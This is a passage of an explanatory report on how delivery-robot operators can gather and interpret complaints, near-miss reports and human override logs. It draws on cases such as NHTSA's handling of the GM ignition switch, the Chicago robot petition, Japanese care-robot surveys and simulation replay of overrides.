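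*Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* tested three older models, which matched human coders on the general subject of a complaint 78 to 81% of the time and on the narrower category 64 to 70% of the time. Two of them matched the coders on harm to the patient about 75% of the time, but with a kappa below 0.18. All three did poorly on severity, so potential severity is the field where an operator most needs to check a model's coding.

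Bharati and colleagues gave newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, a harder task. The models had to fill in six fields for each of 4,194 fatal crashes, using police narratives that averaged 35 words, and could answer "unknown". All six models answered "unknown" more than half the time. When they gave a specific answer, it differed from the official record in 5.5 to 12% of cases.

The best model agreed with the record on whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved in 97.5% of crashes. For light conditions, no model agreed with the record in as many as 1% of crashes, because the models nearly always output "unknown". A crude set of keyword rules did about as well overall as the best model, with a kappa of 0.26 compared with 0.28.

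The models may be more capable than the test suggests. They received a whole year of narratives at once, about 500 on average, and when they disagreed with the official record, the record may sometimes have been wrong. Still, no model can find the light conditions in a narrative that does not mention them. A robot operator has an easier job because it can take the light, weather and position from other records and use the model only for what the complainant alone knows.

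An operator with enough hand-coded complaints could also train its own model on them. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky crash narratives in which a model trained for one question beat general language models at a much lower cost.

Vague complaints need a human reader. In *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026), a model screened 30 restaurant reviews and missed one of the 17 that described a safety risk. That review mentioned only an "unpleasant smell". With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 29%.

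### What robot owners complain about

The largest test on robots themselves comes from Honig and colleagues, who read 10,072 Amazon reviews of robot vacuum cleaners, pool cleaners, lawnmowers and grill cleaners. Two people labelled each failure, and a third settled disagreements. They found 119 recurring failures and grouped them into twelve types:

- failure to complete the task
- poor robustness, such as parts breaking
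- too much effort for the user
- incompatibility with the home
- unsuitable design
- a poor method of doing the task
- poor value for money
- safety
- charging and battery trouble
- user confusion
- poor service
- connection and update problems

Star ratings were a poor guide to which reviews described a failure. Of the five-star reviews, 24% described at least one, while 6% of the one-star reviews described none. A statistical model that used the twelve types to predict the rating was right 70% of the time, but guessing five stars every time would have been right 65% of the time.

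Safety failures had very little effect on ratings, and reviewers were unusually likely to mention them in passing. Honig and colleagues suggest that this is partly because such failures were rare and mostly involved damage to property. But some were potentially serious, such as wheels that kept turning after the owner picked the robot up. An operator that reads only the angriest complaints could easily miss failures like this.

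The researchers also trained BERT, a language model, to find failures in the vacuum cleaner reviews. It found 90% of the reviews that described a failure, and 91% of the reviews it flagged did describe one. Separate versions identified technical failures with 87% accuracy, problems in the interaction with people or surroundings with 78%, and service problems with 77%. The weaker result for interaction matters for sidewalk robots, because blocked ramps and frightened pedestrians are interaction problems.

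A follow-up, *Perceived Failure Severity of Domestic Robots* (2025), used a related model, RoBERTa, to analyse the sentiment of the 8,306 vacuum cleaner reviews. Sentiment may show how serious a failure seemed to the owner, but it is a weak guide to potential severity if people mention dangerous failures calmly.

### How NHTSA missed the ignition switch

Good complaints are of little use if nobody connects them. In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion told NHTSA that the engine had shut off three times when their knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles an hour. The cause was an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position, which also disabled the air bags. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under "Unknown or Other" and a code for headlight switches. General Motors (GM) did not start recalling the cars until February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved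 114 death claims.

The DOT Office of Inspector General found weaknesses at every stage of NHTSA's complaint screening. In 2014 the agency received nearly 78,000 complaints, or about 330 per working day. One employee read them all and spent about half his day on other duties, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. He forwarded roughly 10% to eight specialists, and nothing ensured that anyone looked at the rest again. The specialists were supposed to search all complaints for similar cases, but four admitted they did not do so consistently.

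GM's reports were also hard to connect, because the company filed descriptions of the same fault under engine, electrical and steering codes. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire".

While investigating a fatal Chevrolet Cobalt crash, a Wisconsin state trooper searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignition switches turning off while the car was moving. The trooper's February 2007 report concluded that the switch had probably prevented the air bags from deploying. GM sent the report to NHTSA that June, but neither of the two employees who reviewed it noted the link between the switch and the air bags.

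In November 2007 an NHTSA panel considered investigating air bag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion. The proposal cited four deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes. The panel declined, partly because it wrongly thought the circumstances of the crashes explained why the air bags had not deployed. An investigator also argued that the two cars drew complaints about as often as similar cars. The panel asked for the problem to be monitored, but the employee responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over.

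By the time of the recall, NHTSA had received 9,266 complaints about the affected models, though not all concerned the switch. In the final year or so, it received 926 and forwarded only 27 for further review. Eleven of those alleged that front air bags had failed to deploy. The specialists dismissed them with notes such as "minimal hazard" or "no actionable trend indicated".

A small operator can make the same mistake. Suppose the invented fleet of 100 robots receives ten complaints with a common cause, none of them alarming on its own. If a screener forwards one complaint in ten without looking for patterns, there is only a 7% chance that the specialists will see at least three of them. Staff should therefore code every complaint and compare it with all earlier ones, including those they had set aside.

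In *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues tested whether a statistical alarm could have helped. Their method flagged car models with an unusually large share of the complaints about a component. It flagged 19 of the 24 recalled GM models before the recall, with an average lead of 7.4 years. That is encouraging, but the researchers, most of whom work for a company called DrivePulse, knew which fault to look for. They selected the relevant alarms from 15,490 across all cars, and nobody knows how many of the others were false.

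A later audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), found that NHTSA still lacked a complete system for ranking possible defects by risk. Staff complained of being overwhelmed by correspondence, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023). A senior official replied that missing internal deadlines did not prove that the agency's safety work was inadequate.

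### Two very different counts from Chicago

Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents to the city of Chicago for 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk, according to GovTech. Some involved harm to the robots, such as one that ended up in a canal. The incident report form in Robertson's petition had received more than 350 reports by 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*, and more than 1,000 by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

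If "a handful" means five, the companies reported one incident every 6,000 miles, while the petition's December figure works out to one every 86 miles. The companies' permits require them to report injuries, while the most common subject on the petition's form was obstruction, such as a robot stopped in the middle of a sidewalk. The gap therefore does not show that the companies hid 69 of every 70 incidents. Most people who found the form were probably already unhappy with the robots. Nobody has verified the entries, and several may describe the same event.

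The form also does not record how much the robots were in use, so the rise in reports does not show that they became more dangerous. The later total includes reports from months of 2026 that the mileage figure does not cover. Publicity may also have prompted more reports, especially after two robots crashed into bus shelters in March.

The petition still contains evidence that is missing from the companies' count. The reports came from 30 zip codes, including from people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches. Robertson also mentions collisions with pets and cyclists in Jordan (2025), *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries*. Even if nine in ten of the December reports were mistaken or duplicates, about 35 would remain. The reports are worth checking against the robots' logs, one location at a time, though they can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

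In December 2025 Chicago created a 311 category for concerns about the robots, as the GRASP Lab article notes. Popular Science reports that the city did so because incidents had become so common. The category lets residents complain without supporting a campaign. But 311 receives more than two million requests a year, and the city's inspector general found that no city body was responsible for using the data to improve services citywide, so someone still has to review the robot complaints as a group.

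### People who do not complain

Where complaints come from depends partly on who knows how to complain. Most of the petition's reports came from Chicago's North Side, where Serve had launched many of its robots, but where Robertson had also handed out flyers. Bill Conway, the alderman for the area where Coco's robots were first tested, told Axios that his office had received only a handful of questions. His residents may have had few problems, or they may not have thought of contacting him. Product reviews have a similar bias. Honig and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of people never wrote reviews and only about 10% always or almost always did.

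Disabled people can face extra barriers to complaining. A blind pedestrian may not be able to find the QR code on a moving robot, and a deaf person may be unable to use a voice-only phone line. Someone who gives up a route because robots keep blocking it will have nothing more to report, so complaints may fall as the harm becomes permanent.

Operators should therefore ask people directly. They could pay disabled residents to test routes with them, and arrange regular calls with local disability organisations. They should also ask a random sample of residents, including those who have never complained, a question such as "Have you changed your route because of a robot in the past month?" Several Chicago aldermen have surveyed their wards, but a survey open to anyone tends to attract people with strong opinions, as a petition does.

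Staff can also estimate how many events go unreported. Suppose the invented fleet receives 16 complaints about blocked ramps in one district and four in another. Staff watch a random sample of video from each district and find 40 blockages in each sample. Eight of the blockages in the first sample match a complaint, compared with two in the second. The estimated reporting rates are therefore 20% and 5%, which gives an estimated total of 80 blockages in each district (16 ÷ 0.20 and 4 ÷ 0.05). The second district may have as many blocked ramps as the first, despite receiving fewer complaints.

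The estimate for the second district is very rough because it depends on two matches. The video shows 40 blockages and two of the four complaints concern others, so the true total is at least 42, but it could plausibly be several hundred. The estimate is too uncertain to use for ranking the districts, but it is a good reason to watch more video from the second district before assuming that its residents are satisfied.

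## How are near misses detected, and why are many never reported?

A near miss leaves no damage to repair and nobody to compensate, so it enters an operator's records only if the robot's software flags it or a person reports it. The software catches events that fit an existing rule. People can also describe events that nobody anticipated, but they often don't report them.

### Flagging events by rule

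A delivery robot constantly measures its speed, its tilt and its distance from nearby objects. Software can search these measurements for signs of trouble and save the video from a few seconds before and after. A common sign is a low *time to collision*, the time left before contact if both parties keep moving as they are:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

If a robot is 1.5 m from a pedestrian and the gap is closing at 1.5 m/s, the time to collision is 1 second.

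A time to collision of 1 second can be safe or dangerous, depending on the robot's speed. Suppose a robot approaching a stationary pedestrian takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, the gap is 1.5 m and the robot needs about 1 m to stop, so it stops half a metre short. At 5 m/s (18 km/h, the top speed of Serve's newest sidewalk robots), the gap is 5 m but the robot needs almost 8 m to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian at about 12 km/h. For a fleet that drives at different speeds, comparing the gap with the robot's stopping distance is safer than using one time limit.

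Operators can add other rules to cover some of the gaps:

| Rule | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | A close pass alongside someone, when the gap is not closing | A fast approach that ends with room to spare |
| Hard braking | A person or car detected late | A hazard the robot never detected |
| Bumper contact | A knock too light to notice on video | A touch anywhere other than the bumper |
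| Tilt | A wheel dropping off a kerb | A person tripping over a level robot |
| Protective stop (an automatic halt when something comes too close) | A person stepping into the robot's path | Danger that the halt itself creates |

None of these rules would flag the invented case in which a waiting robot blocked a woman's way onto the sidewalk. The robot was level and standing still, nothing touched it, and the danger came from a car. Once someone reports such a case, an engineer can write a rule for it, such as "flag any stop of more than 20 seconds on a kerb ramp".

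Detection rules also have to suit the type of robot. OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California*, an AI-generated summary of press reports, describes a humanoid robot that moved erratically during a restaurant performance and broke dishes until staff restrained it. Rules written for driving would probably have missed this, because the danger came from how the robot moved while staying in one place.

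### Where to set the threshold

Loosening the detection threshold catches more near misses but also sends reviewers more harmless clips. Suppose a fleet of 100 robots has 60,000 encounters with pedestrians in 30 days, 40 of which are near misses, and a reviewer needs two minutes per clip.

| Flag if time to collision is below (invented fleet) | Near misses flagged, out of 40 | False alarms | Review time |
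|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 12 | 60 | 2.4 hours |
| 1.0 second | 26 | 600 | 21 hours |
| 1.5 seconds | 34 | 4,200 | 141 hours |

Loosening the threshold from 1 second to 1.5 finds eight more near misses but requires 15 hours of video for each. The remaining six do not involve a closing gap, so no reasonable threshold will find them. An operator could use the looser threshold only where a mistake would be worst, such as at road crossings.

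Busy streets make it harder to choose a threshold. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) is based on a week of walking alongside commercial delivery robots at each of two sites in Seoul. At the more crowded site, people walked fast, often while on the phone, and rarely looked down at the knee-high robots. Near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps were frequent. At both sites, people consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely yielded. On a street like the crowded one, a 1-second rule could flag so many encounters that reviewers would be tempted to tighten it to flag fewer, which would mean treating it as normal for pedestrians to jump out of a robot's way.

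Staff who hear too many false alarms can also learn to ignore real ones. The Association for Technical Aids, a Japanese foundation, collects reports of accidents and near misses with care equipment for the health ministry. Its notice to prefectures, *「介護機器の安全利用に関する整理・報告・発信」について* (2026), describes a care home where a sensor kept signalling from a room that had a visitor. Staff assumed it was a false alarm and left it. Some of these systems cannot show a new call until someone clears the old one, so the staff were late to notice that a resident in another room had got out of bed.

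In another case, a sensor that reads heartbeat and breathing reported that a resident had left the bed when they were still in it. Staff did not think this was serious. But the sensor reports an empty bed when it detects no heartbeat, so the same message could mean that the resident had died.

### What people see

In *Robots Among Us*, Alexander (2022) describes what students saw when they followed small delivery robots around San José and a nearby shopping mall for 12 hours. The robots hit nobody but had several kinds of close call. People accounted for 43% of the recorded close calls and incidents, and animals such as dogs for 14%. Some of the most worrying events involved fast-moving drivers and cyclists who did not see the robot. In nine hours of observation, robots also got stuck nine times and tipped over three times. Bystanders rescued them each time, including a construction worker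 who freed one from wires on a building site.

The city did not allow the robots to record anything during the trial, so there was no video to check. The students also interviewed 26 residents and 13 representatives of community organisations, none of whom mentioned seeing or hearing of a robot bumping into anyone or blocking the sidewalk. Many may never have encountered a robot, but an operator who relied on what residents said would have concluded there was little to worry about.

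Staff who work with a robot every day can notice things that no sensor measures. The Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Japanese consultancy, collected 27 near misses and accidents in *介護ロボットを安全に使うためのポイント集* (2021), a guide to using care robots safely. In one case, someone had put a portable toilet down with one leg on a sensor mat. The toilet wobbled, and a resident nearly fell while moving onto it, although both devices may have been working perfectly.

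A near-miss form needs the same basic questions as a complaint form. The Association for Technical Aids also asks what people were doing at the time, how the event felt and why the reporter thinks it happened. Reporters can attach a photograph or sketch and say whether the association may contact them. For robots, a useful extra question would be "What stopped this from being worse?" The answer might be a safeguard the operator can rely on, such as automatic braking, or luck, such as a driver who happened to look up.

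Staff can compare the rule's flags with people's reports to estimate how many near misses neither one catches, just as they can compare complaints with video. Suppose the 1-second rule flags 26 near misses in the invented fleet and people report ten, six of which the rule also flagged. If the rule catches the same 60% of all near misses, the total is about 43 (26 ÷ 0.6), although the two lists contain only 30 different events. This estimate is too high if people mostly report events the rule cannot detect, and too low if both miss some kinds of event.

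### How aviation protects people who report

Many of the most useful reports come from people who made a mistake, and they have good reason to keep quiet. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 to deal with this problem. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seemed unsafe, and the system gives them three incentives to do so.

The first is confidentiality. Reports go to NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Unlike the FAA, NASA cannot fine anyone or take away a licence. Its analysts may phone the reporter for more information. They then send back the part of the form with the reporter's name and remove identifying details from the report.

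Limited immunity gives people a reason to report a mistake that the FAA might discover anyway. If the FAA does discover it, the returned slip proves that the person filed a report. The FAA will then normally waive the penalty if the person reported within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and had no recorded violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still put the violation on record.

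Finally, reporters can see that somebody reads their reports. NASA alerts the people who can fix an urgent hazard, publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter called *Callback*, and keeps a public database. Japan's care-equipment scheme offers similar feedback through the health ministry's *福祉用具ヒヤリハット事例集2024* (2025), which turns reports from care providers and municipalities into worked examples for staff.

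A robot operator can easily copy the feedback, and could promise not to punish a supervisor who reports an honest lapse of attention. Confidentiality is harder in a small company. If 12 supervisors work a shift and the log records who was watching robot 47 at 17:42, removing the name from a report will do little to hide the supervisor's identity. An outside organisation that received reports from several operators could protect supervisors better.

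### What Japanese care homes report

The most direct evidence on robot near misses comes from a survey by the Mitsubishi Research Institute, *介護ロボットの安全利用に関する調査研究事業 報告書* (2021). In autumn 2020 the institute wrote to 1,517 Japanese care facilities that had introduced care robots, and 639 replied. In the previous year, 89 of them (14%) had experienced at least one near miss with a robot, and 29 (4.5%) at least one accident that needed medical attention.

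The facilities that gave numbers reported about 370 near misses and 72 accidents, or roughly five near misses per accident. Nobody knows the true ratio, but five is low enough to suggest that many near misses went unrecorded. The institute suspects that facilities overlook minor ones.

Its interviews show how this can happen. One facility said that a robot used to lift residents sometimes hit the toilet door or a wheelchair, but that a slight bump did not count as a near miss. In another case, staff kept forcing a lifting robot to work with a new bed that was too low for it to fit under. The account describes this as dangerous but below the level of a near miss, even though near-miss reports are meant to capture this kind of event.

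Most of the survey's cases involve bed sensors and similar monitoring equipment, which most people would not call robots. The survey is therefore better evidence about how staff report problems than about how mobile robots behave.

Reports also seldom reached anyone who could change the design. Only 49 facilities (8%) said they passed near misses on to the manufacturer, although nearly half left that group of questions blank. Of the 23 manufacturers that replied to a separate survey, 13 had never received a report of an accident or near miss from a facility. If ten facilities each had a near miss with the same faulty lift, and each had an 8% chance of reporting it, the manufacturer would have less than a one in five chance of hearing from at least two of them.

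### Effort, silence and fear

Reporting takes time, and someone who has escaped unhurt has little to gain from it. Li Gordon-Washington spent half a day on the phone after a robot bumped into her in Philadelphia. Few people would do the same after a near miss. For supervisors, who may be watching several robots, even a five-minute form is a burden. A button that saves the last minute of video would let them mark the event immediately and explain it at the end of the shift.

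Unclear procedures make reporting more work. In the Japanese survey, 84% of facilities had no manual for accidents or near misses with robots and similar equipment. While 73% had a clear way to report them inside the facility, only about half had one for reporting them outside it.

People also stop reporting when nothing seems to happen, as with the Chicago residents who described the city's 311 line as a "black hole". Only 7% of the Japanese facilities said manufacturers sent them information about near misses. Staff who never hear about problems elsewhere have little reason to think their own reports are useful.

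Fear of punishment is harder to measure, because people who are afraid to report are also unlikely to say so. A lawsuit against Figure AI, a US humanoid robot developer, shows what an employee might fear. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. His lawyers say that Figure fired him in September, days after he made his "most direct and documented safety complaints" (Newsio, 2025). He alleges that he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull.

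Gruendel also alleges that Figure dismissed several of his concerns because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). Two months before he sued, a funding round had valued the company at $39 billion, about 15 times its value in early 2024 (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). In his complaint, he claims that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors. He also describes a malfunction that left a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door (Particle.news, *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*).

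Figure denies the claims, says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and has said it will fight the suit. These accounts date from around the time of the filing, before any court had ruled on the allegations.

If the account of the refrigerator is true, the event was an incident because it caused damage, but it could have done far more harm than scratching a door. Employees who read about the case may keep such events to themselves, whoever is right about the dismissal. A confidential system like NASA's would not have solved Gruendel's problem, because it protects people who admit their own mistakes, whereas a head of safety has to criticise other people's decisions openly. That job needs different protection, such as a direct line to the board.

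### Mistaking luck for safety

Some near misses go unreported because the people involved see them as successes. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested this in a series of experiments. In the first, students and NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had cut corners before launching an unmanned spacecraft. One group read that the mission went well, another that a fault appeared but the craft survived by chance, and a third that the same fault destroyed the mission.

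The manager made the same decisions in every version. Participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and significantly lower after the failure. If managers judge robot supervisors the same way, they will see a robot's near miss with a cyclist as evidence of good supervision.

The next experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might disable it. In the version in Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement, everyone received the same data on failures, but only one group also received a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt that the risk was lower, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

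Staff can reasonably learn something from an escape, but usually not much. Suppose staff at the invented fleet find that robots sometimes enter a crossing too late. They think the chance of a car hitting the robot on each late entry is either 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and consider the two equally likely, so their average estimate is 5.5%. Then five robots enter late and none is hit. The probability of five escapes in a row is 59% if the true risk is 1 in 10, and 95% if it is 1 in 100. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the higher risk is correct falls to 38%, which lowers the staff's average estimate to about 4.4%. That drop is much too small to justify a supervisor's conclusion that late entries are harmless.

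The way people describe a near miss also affects how they judge the risk. According to an abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), later research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimated danger and took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. "Robot stopped 20 cm from child" is therefore a better heading for a report than "No contact, robot stopped normally".

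Managers can influence which description staff choose. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems during unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. The study found that NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This is a correlation within one unusual organisation, but it fits the experiments. Tinsley also attributes organisations' failure to learn from near misses to poor leadership and more basic psychology.

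The problem may get worse as robots improve. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue, without new data, that repeated good experiences with an AI system can make people rely on it more than they should, and that serious failures are too rare to correct this. A supervisor who has watched a robot cross the same road safely 500 times may well pay less attention the next time.

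### When more reports are good news

The number of reports depends on both the number of events and people's willingness to report them:

reports = near misses × share reported

Suppose a robot fleet has 200 near misses in one quarter and staff report 10% of them, or 20. The operator then introduces a simpler form and promises not to punish honest mistakes. In the next quarter, near misses fall to 150, but staff report 30% of them, or 45. Reports have more than doubled even though near misses have fallen by a quarter. A manager who had promised the board fewer near-miss reports would be tempted to scrap the new form.

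In the Japanese survey, 24% of the 195 facilities with a committee on the safe use of robots and similar equipment reported a near miss in the past year, compared with 9% of the other 444. Committees may help staff to notice and report near misses, but better reporting probably explains only part of the difference. Facilities with committees were also more likely to report accidents (7% compared with 4%), which are harder to overlook. These facilities may use more robots, and some set up their committees because they had already had many accidents or near misses.

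A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. The Association for Technical Aids' *都道府県等を通じて、情報収集した事故及びヒヤリハット情報* counts 456 reports of accidents and near misses with care equipment between April 2023 and March 2025, with 326 in the first year and 130 in the second. Care equipment is unlikely to have become 60% safer in a year. Providers may have sent in a backlog of old cases at first, or lost interest in reporting.

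Surgical robots provide a much larger set of reports. These reports are a poor guide to how a delivery robot fails, because a surgeon steers the robot throughout, but they show how to interpret the counts. US rules require manufacturers to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, even if nobody was hurt. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 FDA reports from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, but 8,061 (76%) were device malfunctions, such as burnt or broken pieces of an instrument falling into the patient.

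The use of surgical robots grew rapidly over this period, so the researchers divided the number of reports by the number of operations. From 2007 onwards, reported injuries and deaths stayed fairly steady at about 83 per 100,000 procedures. This rate depends on hospitals and manufacturers reporting consistently, which the researchers could not check. A report of a death or injury also does not prove that the robot caused it.

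A robot operator has a check that the FDA lacked, because its software can count some near misses automatically. If staff reports double while the number of automatic flags per kilometre stays the same, better reporting is a more likely explanation than a rise in near misses. The comparison works only if engineers don't change the thresholds for flagging. It is also of little use for dangers that the rules cannot detect, so reviewers should still read the new reports for anything they have not seen before.

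## What does a human override say about the robot?

When a supervisor takes over a robot, the software logs the command automatically, so nobody has to volunteer a report. This makes the override log more complete than complaints or near-miss forms. But an entry usually records only what the person did, and an engineer also needs to know why they did it and what the robot would have done without the override.

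In the invented case of the blocked kerb ramp, the robot was blocking a wheelchair user, but the logged reason was "obstruction". An engineer could easily take that to mean that something was blocking the robot.

### Sorting overrides

It helps to record who acted, who asked for help, what the person did and why.

The log records a remote supervisor's commands and any press of the stop button by a nurse or a cook, but a push from a passer-by may appear only as a wheel that turned without the motor. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, cites researchers who watched online videos and saw seven pedestrians push a stuck delivery robot. One person then walked beside the robot with their arms around it.

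A robot that requests help has at least detected that it is in difficulty. An override the robot did not request is usually more worrying, because the software may not have detected a problem. For example, a robot that fails to detect a glass panel will not request help to avoid it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot arms by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), describes intervention triggered by a robot's own uncertainty as immature. Driving along a sidewalk is a different task, but a sidewalk robot can also be wrong while registering little uncertainty.

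A person overriding a robot may stop it, steer it, push it or only give advice, such as confirming that it is safe to cross. Advice is easy to leave out when counting overrides because the robot keeps driving itself. It still matters, since a supervisor had chosen the route in one of Coco's crashes.

The reason for an override largely determines what an engineer should check:

| Reason | Invented example | What to check |
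|---|---|---|
| Danger | Supervisor stops a robot as a van turns across its path | Detection and prediction software |
| Stuck | Supervisor steers round a parked bicycle | Route planning |
| Courtesy | Supervisor pulls over for a pushchair | Whether the robot gives way enough |
| Rule | City requires a person to approve every crossing | Nothing, but count these separately |
| Habit | Supervisor slows every robot outside a school, even on Sundays | Training, or a hazard missing from the map |

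Habitual overrides deserve more attention than they tend to get. A supervisor who routinely overrides the robot outside a school may be overcautious, or may know that a football club meets there on Sundays.

### What a useful log contains

An operator can fill in most of the log automatically and ask the supervisor only for the reason. For the blocked ramp, a fuller entry might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
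|---|---|
| Robot, time and place | Robot 47, 17:42, north-east ramp |
| Software and map versions | Software 8.1, map of 3 May |
| In control beforehand | Robot |
| Who acted, and who asked | Remote supervisor, after a phone call |
| Action | Reverse, 2 m, 6 seconds |
| Reason | Robot blocking wheelchair user |
| Robot's next planned action | Wait on ramp for a gap in traffic |
| Supervisor's workload | 8 robots, 1 other request open |
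| Video delay | 0.4 seconds |
| Was it necessary? | Yes, according to a reviewer the next day |
| Linked records | One complaint, no near-miss report |

The robot's next planned action is probably the most useful field here. It shows that the robot was going to stay on the ramp, which helps an engineer find the misplaced waiting point. The software has to save this plan at the moment of the override, because an engineer may not be able to reconstruct it after an update.

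The log also has to show who was in control before the override. Rojas reports that after a video showed a Serve robot repeatedly bumping into a man's mobility scooter in Los Angeles, the company said nobody had been steering the robot remotely. Without a reliable record of who was in control, an operator could spend days looking for a software fault when a supervisor had made a mistake, or the other way around.

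Workload and video delay help to explain late overrides. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 60 cm during a 0.4-second video delay, before the supervisor begins to react.

### Would the robot have coped?

Nobody can see what would have happened without an override, but engineers can estimate it by replaying the event in simulation:

1. They rebuild the scene from the robot's recordings, starting several seconds before the override.
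2. They load the software and map versions that the robot was using, and delete the human command.
3. They let the simulated robot drive on. In a *closed-loop* simulation, its choices change what happens next, so it can move into the path of a car that it avoided in reality.
4. They repeat the run many times with small changes, such as a slightly faster car or a noisier sensor reading.
5. They count how often the run ends in contact, a blocked path or a safe stop.

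Suppose a supervisor in the invented fleet stops a robot just before a crossing. In 200 replays, the robot stops by itself 150 times, crosses safely 20 times and gets hit by a car 30 times. The estimated chance of a collision is 15%, give or take about five percentage points from random variation alone. The override was clearly sensible, even though there was no collision in 85% of the replays.

Google's first disengagement report to California, which covered about 424,000 miles driven by its self-driving cars up to November 2015, listed 69 occasions when a test driver took over for safety. Google replayed them in simulation and found that the car would have touched something in 13 cases, or 19%. The other 56 takeovers were not necessarily mistakes, because the drivers had to decide before they could know the outcome.

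Delivery robot companies already have some of the tools needed to judge past overrides, though they use them for the slightly different purpose of testing driving software. Serve is introducing closed-loop tests in reconstructed environments, according to Scott (2026) in *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ: SERV) Bets NVIDIA DRIVE Deal…*. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery app Baemin and builds its own robots, tests its software on virtual roads before testing outdoors. 류 (2026) reports in *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증* that this has shortened the company's outdoor testing by 40%.

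Replay has two serious weaknesses. First, the simulated people may not behave like real ones. If a cyclist slowed down because the robot stopped, a replay that repeats the cyclist's recorded path will be wrong once the simulated robot keeps going. Second, the scene may lack the hazard that made the override necessary. If the robot's sensors missed a glass panel, a scene built from their data may leave it out, and the simulated robot will drive straight through the place where the panel stood. A reviewer should therefore compare the scene with the video before accepting that an override was unnecessary.

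Hospital prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses, shows why someone has to judge whether an override was justified. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about patients with poor kidney function. When reviewers checked a sample against patients' records, they judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. The override rates alone would not have shown that the allergy warnings needed fixing, while doctors should have followed the kidney warnings.

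### Choosing a measure

Operators can divide overrides by kilometres, deliveries or crossings, or report the share of distance that the robots drove unaided. The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose the invented fleet works in two districts, and all the overrides happen at crossings:

| Invented fleet, 30 days | Suburb | City centre |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 30,000 km | 30,000 km |
| Deliveries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
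| Crossings | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Overrides | 300 | 600 |
| Average length of override | 20 m | 10 m |
| Overrides per 1,000 km | 10 | 20 |
| Overrides per 1,000 deliveries | 30 | 30 |
| Overrides per 1,000 crossings | 10 | 4 |
| Share of distance unaided | 99.98% | 99.98% |

The city centre's override rate is twice as high per kilometre, the same per delivery and much lower per crossing. An engineer who wants to know how well the robots cross roads should use the rate per crossing. A manager planning shifts needs the number of overrides per supervisor per hour.

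Companies like to publish the share of distance their robots drive unaided, but this figure is the hardest to interpret. In December 2026 Woowa reported that its robots in Seoul's Gangnam district covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. Both Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, and Lim (2026), in *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, attribute the figure to the company. Lee's headline says "journeys", but the figure refers to distance, so a robot could need help on every journey and still reach 99.2%.

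The remaining 0.8% is 8 metres in every kilometre, which could mean one 8-metre intervention per kilometre or one 80-metre intervention every 10 km. Woowa's robots drive about 7,000 km a month on their own, so 0.8% of the total would be about 56 km. At 8 metres each, that is about 7,000 interventions a month, or one every 3.6 minutes of the 14-hour working day. At 80 metres each, it is 700 a month, or one every 36 minutes. A supervisor could easily handle an intervention every 36 minutes, but one every 3.6 minutes would leave little time to watch for trouble.

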